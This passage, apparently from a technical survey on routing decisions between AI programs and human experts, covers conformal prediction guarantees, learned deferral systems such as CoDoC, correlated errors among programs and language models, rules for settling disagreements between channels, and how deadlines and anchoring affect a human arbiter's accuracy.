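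The guarantee is that the set contains the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The literature uses "coverage" for this probability too. The guarantee requires the new case and the earlier ones to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. It holds even for a bad program, which just produces larger sets. But *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the new case and the sample of earlier cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that an unusual sample could therefore lead to misses on nearly all future cases. Because the guarantee is an average, a miss rate of one in 10,000 takes only 9,999 earlier cases here (with fewer, the sets must contain every possible answer). The claim in the previous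 subsection took 30,000 because it provides 95% assurance about the particular system that the organisation has built.

A system with a 95% guarantee can be wrong on more than 5% of the cases it decides automatically. Suppose it produces prediction sets for 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and 50 of the sets leave out the correct answer. If 200 sets contain both answers, they can't miss, so all 50 misses fall among the other 800. If each of those 800 sets contains one answer, the automated decisions have an error rate of 6.25%.

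The average can also hide a badly served group. If the sets contain the right answer for only 59% of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the population, but for 99% of everyone else, the overall rate is still 95%. Ideally the guarantee would hold for each case, but *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that this is impossible without assumptions about the data. Intuitively, the exact case has usually never occurred before, so earlier cases can't show how often the program gets it right.

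One could instead protect every group above a certain size by requiring a much lower overall miss rate. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) gives the calculation for groups that make up at least 10% of the population. If the overall miss rate is at most 0.5%, then even if every miss fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 5%. The drawback is that everyone gets the very wide prediction sets that 99.5% coverage requires.

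A less demanding approach is to name the groups in advance and calibrate for those, as *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) does in a general form. But small groups provide few cases to calibrate on. In predictions of the course of Alzheimer's disease, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that calibrating each subgroup separately could shrink a rare subgroup's prediction band to a fifth of the usual width while failing to cover its patients. Groups not named in advance get only the average guarantee.

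### CoDoC and what followed

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is an early medical system that learned when to rely on a model's score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. CoDoC works with a finished diagnostic program that the hospital can't modify. It uses only the program's score, not the image, to decide whether to use the program's answer or send the case to clinicians.

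To learn when to refer a case to clinicians, CoDoC needs past cases with the program's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate, for each score, whether the clinicians or the program would do better, given how the hospital weighs missed disease against false alarms. It then refers cases at the scores where it estimates the clinicians would do better. With few past cases, many thresholds fit equally well, so CoDoC smooths the estimates before comparing them. On large datasets, a plain search for the best threshold did about as well.

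The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. Compared with two human readers plus arbitration, CoDoC raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% without losing sensitivity, and cut the number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. A different setting instead raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0%.

The results for tuberculosis are more instructive because they show where the method stops working. Dvijotham and colleagues combined CoDoC with five commercial programs that read chest X-rays, and it improved three of them. For the two strongest, they gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and choosing up to ten separate ranges of scores to refer. Even then, it gained almost nothing. The radiologists may have been right on some cases that these programs got wrong, but the programs' scores didn't distinguish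 those cases from the rest.

All of these workflows were simulated on past cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting "hypothetical". The later studies below also used past cases, and their results are mixed.

Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands gave a mammography program a separate measure of uncertainty, because its estimated probability of cancer was not always a good guide to whether it was right. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the test. The team set thresholds on half of 41,469 examinations and evaluated them on the other half. The program was certain on 38% of the examinations and decided those alone, while two radiologists read the rest. Recall and cancer detection rates were about the same as when two radiologists read every examination. The program separated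 cancers from healthy cases better when it was certain (an AUROC of 0.96) than when it was not (0.87), and a referral rule depends on that difference. However, the program missed one cancer in an examination it had rated as certain, and the human readers had caught it.

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* reports 86.9% accuracy when a program first read chest X-rays of patients with possible acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, and passed uncertain cases to a physician. The program alone reached 84.7% and the physicians alone 80.8%. The confidence intervals for the combination and the program alone overlap considerably, so the gain over the program could be small.

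Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested learning to defer on 324 chest X-rays that real radiologists had read. Ordinary deferral reached 92.0% accuracy, the same as the program alone. When the router could also send a case to a radiologist together with the program's suggestion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a human. The best router did just as well when its only input was the name of the condition, without the program's output for the individual image, so it had apparently learned which reader was better at which condition. The "radiologist" was the pooled opinion of several, so a single arbiter might do worse.

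### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

A network's class probabilities must add up to 1 across the classes it has learned. If it has learned to distinguish only healthy lungs from pneumonia, it still divides 100% between those two answers when given an X-ray of a collapsed lung. The split can be as uneven as 99 to 1, in which case a system that refers only low-confidence cases to an expert won't refer this X-ray.

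Medical programs have a milder version of this problem whenever they are used at a new hospital. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. For collapsed lungs, the AUROC (how well the network separates patients with the condition from those without) fell from 0.914 to 0.836 for one network and from 0.935 to 0.810 for the other, which had been better on familiar images. Heat maps suggest that this second network had learned to focus on the upper right part of the lung, where collapses are probably overrepresented in CheXpert. All eight of its confident false alarms showed the same pattern.

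Zhang and colleagues then tried *temperature scaling*, a common correction that divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose the constants on 202 CheXpert images, where the networks were underconfident, so the correction raised confidence. On the new hospital's images, ECE barely changed, but average confidence on wrong answers rose in all four combinations of network and condition. In one, it rose from 83.3% to 86.4%, even though the ECE was only about 0.03. ECE can stay this low because collapsed lungs are rare, so most answers are an easy and correct "no" and the errors have little effect on the average.

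Even a successful correction of this kind may not help with referral. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), temperature scaling greatly improved ECE on a standard set of small photographs but did not bring selective prediction closer to its best possible performance. Temperature scaling changes the confidence scores but has little effect on how they rank the cases. Ensembles did improve the ranking. In the same paper, selective classifiers tested on tissue images from a different hospital became "over-confidently wrong" as the data moved away from the training set.

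*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how image distortion reduces the benefit of declining low-confidence cases for models that interpret satellite images. On clean images, declining the least confident 10% of cases improved accuracy on the rest. As the researchers added stronger distortions, such as cloud and motion blur, this improvement shrank to zero. For the most overconfident models it turned negative, so acting on every case would have been more accurate. The area between the actual risk-coverage curve and the best possible one rose from 0.038 to 0.187. In these experiments, the models' own confidence could not be used to detect that the images had changed.

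Retraining the referral rule on local cases helps when a system moves to a new hospital. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved their mammography program from Britain to an American screening centre, its accuracy dropped. They left the program unchanged and retrained CoDoC, the referral rule, on 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers. The combined system's specificity was then 3.2 points higher than the local radiologists', with 55% fewer human readings. But a centre needs local cases with confirmed diagnoses before it can retrain the rule.

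Local data doesn't solve the problem of inputs that are rare everywhere. If a dangerous kind of case turns up once in 50,000, a validation sample of 30,000 has a 55% chance of containing none. That sample could then support a claim of one error in 10,000 even if the program gets every such case wrong. To catch these cases, a system needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the program's confidence in its answer. It could use a separate detector that compares each input with the training data, or refer cases when independent channels conflict.

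## What disagreement between channels shows, and how it is resolved

If a doctor and a program give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, each with 99% confidence, one of them is wrong. Either answer alone would have passed a confidence threshold. Disagreement therefore exposes errors that neither channel reports, but it doesn't show which channel is wrong, so the system still needs a way to decide the case.

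### What two independent channels catch

Suppose a human is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, an AI is right on 85%, and their errors are independent.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 68% | 12% |
| Human wrong | 17% | 3% |

The two channels disagree on 29% of cases and are both wrong on 3%. Only the errors in that 3% go unnoticed. The AI is wrong on 15% of cases, and disagreement exposes four fifths of those errors (12 of the 15 percentage points) without anyone needing to know how confident the AI was.

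The AI is right 96% of the time when the two channels agree (68/71) but only 59% of the time when they disagree (17/29). An arbiter with 80% accuracy is less accurate than the AI overall (85%) but much more accurate than the AI on disputed cases, so those cases are worth referring. Getting 80% of the 29 disputed cases right adds 23.2 points to the 68 from agreed cases, bringing total accuracy to 91.2%.

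Three humans who are each 80% accurate would reach 89.6% accuracy by majority vote. They would need 2.32 human judgments per case on average, even if the third voted only to break ties, while the mixed system needs 1.29.

### When the channels share errors

Now keep the same accuracies but let the errors overlap. If both channels are wrong on a share $w$ of all cases, they disagree on $0.35 - 2w$. With an arbiter who still gets 80% of disputes right, the total error is

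$$w + 0.2\,(0.35 - 2w) = 0.07 + 0.6w$$

The table also gives Cohen's kappa, which *The hybrid confirmation tree* uses to measure dependence between the channels. Kappa is 0 if the channels agree only as often as their accuracies imply, and 1 if they always agree.

| Both wrong | Kappa | Referral rate | Total accuracy | Share of final errors that nobody reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 29% | 91.2% | 34% |
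| 6% | 0.21 | 23% | 89.4% | 57% |
| 9% | 0.41 | 17% | 87.6% | 73% |
| 12% | 0.62 | 11% | 85.8% | 85% |
| 15% | 0.83 | 5% | 84.0% | 94% |

Each extra point of shared error lowers the referral rate by two points. A manager who watches only that rate would see fewer disputes and lower spending on experts, and might well conclude that the system was improving. But in the bottom row, the system as a whole is less accurate than the AI alone.

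### The hybrid confirmation tree

The hybrid confirmation tree is the arrangement in the worked example, with an ordinary second human as arbiter. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger et al.) compared it with showing people the AI's answer as advice. The study used 10 datasets with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths during colonoscopy, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. For each case, it formed every possible pair of people who had judged the case without help, with one as the first human and the other as the tiebreaker.

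The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although the interval for the gain included zero in four of them. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). A second human was necessary in 22% to 49% of cases according to the main results, but the low end is 20% in the paper's cost table.

The gain comes from how people handled disputes:

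| | Share of all cases | Tiebreaker right | Advised human right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first human wrong | 21% | 71% | 34% |
| AI wrong, first human right | 13% | 47% | 80% |

Tiebreakers backed correct AI answers twice as often as people who received advice did, but rejected wrong ones much less often. Since the AI was right in most disputes, the tree did better overall.

The most worrying result here is that tiebreakers were right only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 71% when it was right. If errors were independent, the two rates would be equal, so the cases that fooled the AI tended to fool people too. On these averages, the tiebreakers settled about 21 of every 34 disputes correctly (0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13), about the same as always siding with the AI.

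This fits the results of *The hybrid confirmation tree*, where the tree was more accurate than a human majority vote but less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets. If errors were independent and humans were 80% accurate, the tree would be more accurate than the AI until the AI's accuracy reached 94%. But in the data, humans and AI agreed more than their accuracies implied. With the measured correlations included, the paper's model predicted that the tree would be more accurate than the vote and less accurate than the AI. In five of the six datasets, humans shared more errors with each other than with the AI, which is a reason to mix humans and programs in the first stage.

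The tree also depends on a tiebreaker who can do the task. Across 16 conditions, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with AI advice that came with explanations. The tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three conditions where it was worse involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task unaided people got right 51% of the time.

Both studies recombined judgments that people had already made. No tiebreaker knew that a case was in dispute, spent longer on it for that reason, or had other cases waiting. The results therefore don't measure live arbitration or its delay. In four of the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, different people judged with and without advice, so the researchers had to estimate how often advice changed anyone's mind.

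### Settling a conflict without a person

If the arbiter time is too long, a fixed rule has to settle the conflict. Dolgikh and Mulesa propose four for yes-or-no decisions:

- *Combined confidence* adds up the confidences on each side, and the larger sum wins.
- *Difference of confidences* compares the most confident yes with the most confident no. The decision is yes if the yes is ahead by a set margin.
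- *Voting* counts the yes answers. The decision is yes if the count reaches a set number.
- *Average confidence* compares the average on each side, however many channels are on it.

Suppose one channel returns yes with 95% confidence, and two return no with 75% and 60% confidence. The difference rule has a margin of 10 points, and voting requires two yes answers.

| Rule | For yes | For no | Decision |
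|---|---|---|---|
| Combined confidence | 0.95 | 1.35 | No |
| Difference of confidences | 0.95 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Voting | 1 vote | 2 votes | No |
| Average confidence | 0.95 | 0.675 | Yes |

We can use probability theory to calculate which answer is more likely if the confidences are calibrated, the channels err independently, and yes and no are equally likely before the channels answer. The yes has odds of 19 to 1. The two noes have odds of 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, which multiply to 4.5 to 1. Yes is therefore about four times as likely as no, and the majority is probably wrong. If the yes channel were only 80% confident, its odds would be 4 to 1 and no would be slightly more likely. Choosing the answer with the higher average confidence would still give yes, because averaging gives no extra weight to agreement between two channels.

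With three calibrated channels, choosing the yes-or-no answer with the higher total confidence never overturns the majority. A calibrated channel has at least 50% confidence in its answer, since otherwise it should switch to the other one. The two channels in the majority therefore total at least 100%, which the lone dissenter can't exceed. With more channels, the rule can overturn a majority. For example, two channels at 95% outweigh three at 55%.

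A more serious weakness of the difference rule is that it would almost always favor a channel that reports 99% confidence in every answer, however often that channel was wrong. Networks can be that overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Voting avoids this problem but gives a guess the same weight as a near-certainty. Dolgikh and Mulesa let the choice of rule depend on the application and suggest that designers configure it in advance.

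### How many votes should raise the alarm

The number of votes required also determines which errors the system makes. In a *one-out-of-two* system, either channel can raise the alarm. A *two-out-of-two* system requires both channels to agree, and a *two-out-of-three* system requires any two to agree.

Suppose each channel misses 10% of dangers and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe cases. The channels' errors are independent in the first two columns. In the last column, half of each channel's misses are dangers that every channel misses.

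| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Misses, half of them shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| One-out-of-two | 1% | 9.75% | 5.3% |
| Two-out-of-two | 19% | 0.25% | 14.7% |
| Two-out-of-three | 2.8% | 0.7% | 5.8% |

One-out-of-two nearly eliminates misses but almost doubles the false alarms. Two-out-of-three reduces both but requires a third channel. If 1% of cases are dangerous and errors are independent, one-out-of-two is the better choice only if a miss does at least about 500 times as much harm as a false alarm. A faulty channel that always answers yes would also make a one-out-of-two system raise the alarm on every case, whereas a two-out-of-three system would still need another channel to agree.

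Shared misses remove most of the advantage of extra channels. No voting rule can detect the 5% of dangers that every channel misses, so the extra channels help only with the other half of the misses.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports this trade-off for language-model classifiers that identify members of the public among speakers at city council meetings. When both classifiers in a pair had to agree, the best pair's "member of the public" labels were correct 93.0% of the time. When either classifier was enough, the best pair found 85.4% of the actual members of the public. A majority vote of three classifiers gave the best balance and labelled 87.7% of speakers correctly, more than any classifier alone. All three used the same underlying model but received different inputs, so even closely related channels can correct some of each other's errors.

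Developers can move the hybrid confirmation tree between two extremes by changing only the AI's threshold. If they lower it until the AI always answers yes, a yes from either human is enough. If they raise it until the AI always answers no, both humans must answer yes.

A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two channels, and some systems leave it unsettled. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much after a preset delay. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed.

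### Programs that fail together

Such designs assume that separately written programs rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. Each program had to use simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

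The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed. One program from the University of California at Irvine failed all 323 tests that a particular program from the University of Virginia failed. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

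About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer missed one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people who have never met will get those parts wrong in similar ways. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct.

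The experiment covered one problem and short programs, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work. The original paper concluded only that multiple versions may help, but less than independence predicts. A majority vote among all 27 programs would have been right on every test, since no more than eight failed on the same one. Hardly any project could have paid for 27 versions in 1986, but AI coding agents can now produce many versions cheaply, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

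Independence is also nearly impossible to verify at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming it at those rates. If two programs each fail in one case in 10,000, independence implies that both fail together in one case in 100 million. By the formula in the previous section, supporting that figure would take about 300 million tests without a joint failure.

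### Correlated errors among language models

Language models from different companies might seem independent enough for Dolgikh and Mulesa's all-program first stage, but recent measurements suggest otherwise.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. When two channels are both wrong, comparing their answers reveals an error only if they chose different wrong answers. If two models are both wrong on 10% of four-choice questions, errors would go undetected on 3.3% of all questions with random choice and on 6% at the HELM rate.

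Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had neither in common. As programs improve, their agreement may therefore become weaker evidence that they are right. (These were exam-style questions, and programs that read X-rays could behave differently.)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. For human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3 is typical. A formula in *Odds Law* (2026) converts a correlation $\gamma$ among $n$ voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

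$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three humans with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

The formula describes how much the vote varies, not how often it is wrong. *Odds Law* also shows that correlation is relatively harmless if each voter is more likely right than wrong on every kind of case, because the majority of a large enough committee is still right. But if 10% of cases are so misleading that each voter is right only 30% of the time, a larger committee is more likely to get those cases wrong, and its overall error rate can't fall below about 10%.

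In practice, voting among models has done slightly better than the best single model, or worse. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small language models judged answers with 89.61% accuracy, 0.06 points above the best single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, since models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Giving weaker models an equal vote probably accounts for some of the shortfall.

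Making one model answer in different ways isn't a reliable fix either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a failed effort to reduce shared errors in competition mathematics by giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy, and concludes that the model's ability matters more.

If designers can't remove the correlation between errors, they can allow for it when they choose how many votes to require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. Shared errors could change the number of votes that minimises expected loss, and the fitted model predicted losses on questions not used to fit it.

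All of this requires data on how often the channels are wrong together. A record of disputes can't provide that, so someone has to check a sample of the cases on which the channels agreed. In the worked example with an 80% human and an 85% AI, an audit of 500 agreed cases would find about 21 errors if the channels were independent, but about 54 if both were wrong on 9% of all cases.

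## How accurate and how fast the human arbiter is

Dolgikh and Mulesa assume that the expert is more accurate than the first stage and can answer within the time available. The expert's value depends on how often an answer is both correct and on time. An expert who is right 99% of the time but misses the deadline in one case in ten gives a correct, timely answer in only about 89% of cases.

### The chance of a right answer before the deadline

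An expert's average response time is a poor guide to how often they will meet a deadline. For example, two experts might both average 60 seconds, but one always takes between 50 and 70 seconds, while the other takes 30 seconds on four cases out of five and three minutes on the fifth. If the deadline is 79 seconds, the first expert always meets it and the second misses it on a fifth of cases, despite usually being faster.

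Let $F(t)$ be the probability that the arbiter answers within $t$ seconds, and $q$ the share of those answers that are right. The chance of a right answer in time is then

$$F(t)\,q$$

If a late answer is as bad as a wrong one, the cost rule should replace $q$ with the arbiter's accuracy multiplied by the share of cases answered in time. With a program that is right 97% of the time, a fee of 50 and a loss of 10,000, this product must exceed 97.5% for referral to be worth the fee. An arbiter with 99% accuracy would have to answer in time on at least 98.5% of cases. If the system can still act on the program's answer at the deadline, the same arbiter only has to answer in time on more than a quarter of cases.

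Nuclear engineers have a formula for the chance of a late response. G. W. Hannaman and colleagues developed the *human cognitive reliability* (HCR) model in 1984 to estimate how often a control-room crew would fail to respond within a given time:

$$P(\text{no response by } t) = \exp\left\{-\left[\frac{t/T_{1/2} - d}{s}\right]^{g}\right\}$$

Here $T_{1/2}$ is the median response time, which half of all responses beat. The constants $d$, $s$ and $g$ set the shortest possible response (as a fraction of the median), the spread, and the shape of the curve. They depend on the kind of thinking the task requires:

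- *Skill-based* behaviour is a practised routine ($d$ = 0.7, $s$ = 0.407, $g$ = 1.2).
- *Rule-based* behaviour follows a procedure ($d$ = 0.6, $s$ = 0.601, $g$ = 0.9).
- *Knowledge-based* behaviour means working out what to do when no routine or procedure fits ($d$ = 0.5, $s$ = 0.791, $g$ = 0.8).

The analyst first adjusts the median for experience, stress and the quality of the controls:

$$T_{1/2} = T_{\text{nominal}}\,(1+K_1)(1+K_2)(1+K_3)$$

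In a standard example, a reactor's automatic shutdown fails and the crew has to insert the control rods by hand. This normally takes 25 seconds, 10 to notice the failure and 15 to act. The crew is well trained and the controls are good, so $K_1$ and $K_3$ are zero, but the stress of a possible emergency adds 28%, which makes the median 32 seconds. The crew has 79 seconds, or 2.47 times the median. For skill-based behaviour, the probability of no response in time is

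$$\exp\left\{-\left[\frac{2.47 - 0.7}{0.407}\right]^{1.2}\right\} \approx 0.003$$

The table gives the same probability for shorter deadlines and other kinds of behaviour, with the median fixed at 32 seconds.

| Time available | Skill-based | Rule-based | Knowledge-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 seconds | 24% | 34% | 38% |
| 60 seconds | 2.8% | 14% | 21% |
| 79 seconds | 0.3% | 6% | 13% |

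An arbiter's cases probably fall in the right-hand column more often than a reactor crew's, because the first stage has already handled the routine ones. For cases in that column, the model predicts that about one answer in eight will be late, even if the time allowed is two and a half times the median response time.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Dolby (1990), in *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model*, checked the formula against timings from a full-scale nuclear simulator. The basic framework fitted, but the results were very sensitive to which kind of behaviour the analyst chose, a matter of judgment. Dolby also questioned the methods for estimating the median, particularly when analysts apply simulator timings to a real plant.

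The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, timed crews from eight plants in the 1980s to test and improve the model. The revised version assumes that the logarithm of the response time follows a normal distribution, so the probability that a crew has not responded by time $t$ is $1 - \Phi\big(\ln(t/T_{1/2})/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ measures the spread. For the type of reactor in the example, the average $\sigma$ was between 0.38 and 0.77, depending on the kind of action. With 79 seconds available and a median of 32, that gives a probability of 0.9% to 12%, compared with 0.3% in the original model. The medians also varied, ranging from 220 to 1,021 seconds for isolating a steam generator with a burst tube.

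Later tests had too few crews to settle the question. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes an international study that compared predictions of crew performance with what crews did on a simulator in Halden, Norway. Organisations from ten countries took part, but the study tested only 14 crews. Even if all 14 had completed an action in time, the study could only have shown, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 19% of crews fail. Checking a figure of 0.3% takes about 1,000 trials.

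The formula also does not account for whether the response is correct, so a crew that misreads the situation and does the wrong thing after ten seconds counts as having responded in time.

### Deciding against the clock

Arbiters may meet a deadline by thinking less and staying close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether extra time reduces it. They asked 47 people online to predict whether students would pass a class, using facts about each student and an AI's prediction. On eight of the 36 questions, the researchers had secretly reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per question and 67% when they had 25.

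This suggests giving people more time when the AI's confidence is low, much as a two-stage system does. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 479 new participants and 40 questions. The AI had low confidence (below 75%) on half the questions and was right on 60% of all 40.

| Group | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds per question | 61.9% | 61.8% |
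| AI, about 18 seconds per question | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if its confidence was low, otherwise 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, and participants knew whether its confidence was low or high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time made almost no difference unless participants also knew why they had it. Knowing the AI's confidence might explain the improvement by itself, because no group both knew it and had the same time on every question. The groups in the first and fourth rows both had 25 seconds for the questions in the last column, but seeing the AI's wrong answer lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points. Overall accuracy hardly differed between these two groups because the AI's right answers offset this loss. The last column is more relevant to an arbiter, who mostly gets cases on which the AI might be wrong.

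Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, put people under time pressure more directly. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of logical rules. The best medicine scored 1 and an acceptable one 0.5, and the AI averaged 0.70. In the main experiment, with 316 people, half saw a timer that turned red after the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Some saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. The researchers measured *over-reliance* as how often people gave the same answer as the AI when a better one existed.

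| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timer | 0.66 | 86 | |
| No AI, timer | 0.51 | 44 | |
| AI first, no timer | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| AI first, timer | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| AI after own answer, no timer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| AI after own answer, timer | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

The timer greatly lowered the scores of people working without AI, but the scores of those who saw the AI's answer first fell by only 0.03. However, this second group nearly halved their time per puzzle and followed the AI's bad recommendations much more often. Someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes can therefore become much worse at it with little change in their overall score.

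In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes and found no significant rise in over-reliance. People who had worked against the timer tended to keep hurrying after it disappeared. If arbiters also keep hurrying after a busy period, their decisions in quiet hours might be worse.

These participants were laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks for about half an hour, with small bonuses at stake. Because the researchers assigned the conditions at random, the experiments are good evidence that time pressure and being shown an answer can change how people decide. They can't show how large the effect would be for a radiologist with 20 years' experience, who may recognise a pattern in seconds and knows things that aren't on the screen. Experts might also trust programs less, but they too get tired and use shortcuts, so we can't assume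 that they are immune.

### Whether the expert should judge before seeing the AI's answer

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had nineteen veterinary radiologists examine 40 X-rays of dogs and decide which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with the image. The other eight recorded their own judgment first, then saw the AI's answers and could revise.

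The radiologists who judged first rarely revised their answers after seeing the AI's, changing only 70 of 10,560 judgments, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Their final accuracy was 90%, not significantly different from the 91% of the group that saw the AI's answers from the start. The AI alone reached 94%. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first took no extra time. Times varied far more between individual radiologists, from just over one minute for the fastest to more than six for the slowest.

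The similar totals hide a trade-off. These are the results for the findings on which Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to disagree least, where the reference answers are most reliable:

| | AI shown with the image | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first lowers accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right and raises it by 4 points when the AI is wrong. Taken at face value, these figures mean that judging first improves accuracy overall when the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases. For a radiologist who reads every image, the error rate is far below that threshold, because this AI was wrong on only about 6% of findings. For an arbiter who sees only disputes, it may be above the threshold. In *Beyond AI advice*, the AI was wrong in 13 of every 34 disputes, or 38%. The figures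 for wrong AI answers have standard errors of 2 and 4 points, so the threshold is rough, but it shows why a hospital might reasonably hide the AI's answer from its arbiter and show it to everyone else.

The radiologists anchored less on the AI's findings when those findings were critical, meaning they needed immediate care. When the AI flagged a non-critical finding, radiologists agreed with it in 76% of judgments if they saw the flag from the start and 65% if they judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. This is encouraging for high-impact decisions, but Fogliato and colleagues looked for the difference only after seeing the main results.

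A program's confidence can still influence an expert's when the expert judges first. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 laypeople predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, stating their confidence each time. The AI was right on 80% of its questions, with an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants' average confidence moved closer to that figure while they worked with the AI and stayed closer in the last 40 questions. They always gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's, so the influence must have carried over from earlier questions.

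Their accuracy didn't change significantly and averaged only 64% without the AI's help. Confidence near 80% would suit the AI but be about 16 points too high for them. This is a problem for any rule that compares a human's confidence with a program's and sides with the higher. (Every participant worked with the AI in the middle stage, so there is no group to show how confidence would have changed over 120 questions without one.)

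*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. This fits Dolgikh and Mulesa's condition that the expert must be more accurate than the first stage, but it isn't direct evidence about an arbiter who sees only part of the caseload.

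### Accuracy on the cases that reach the arbiter

A two-stage system decides the easy cases automatically and refers the hard ones to an expert. An expert's average accuracy therefore tends to overstate their accuracy as an arbiter.

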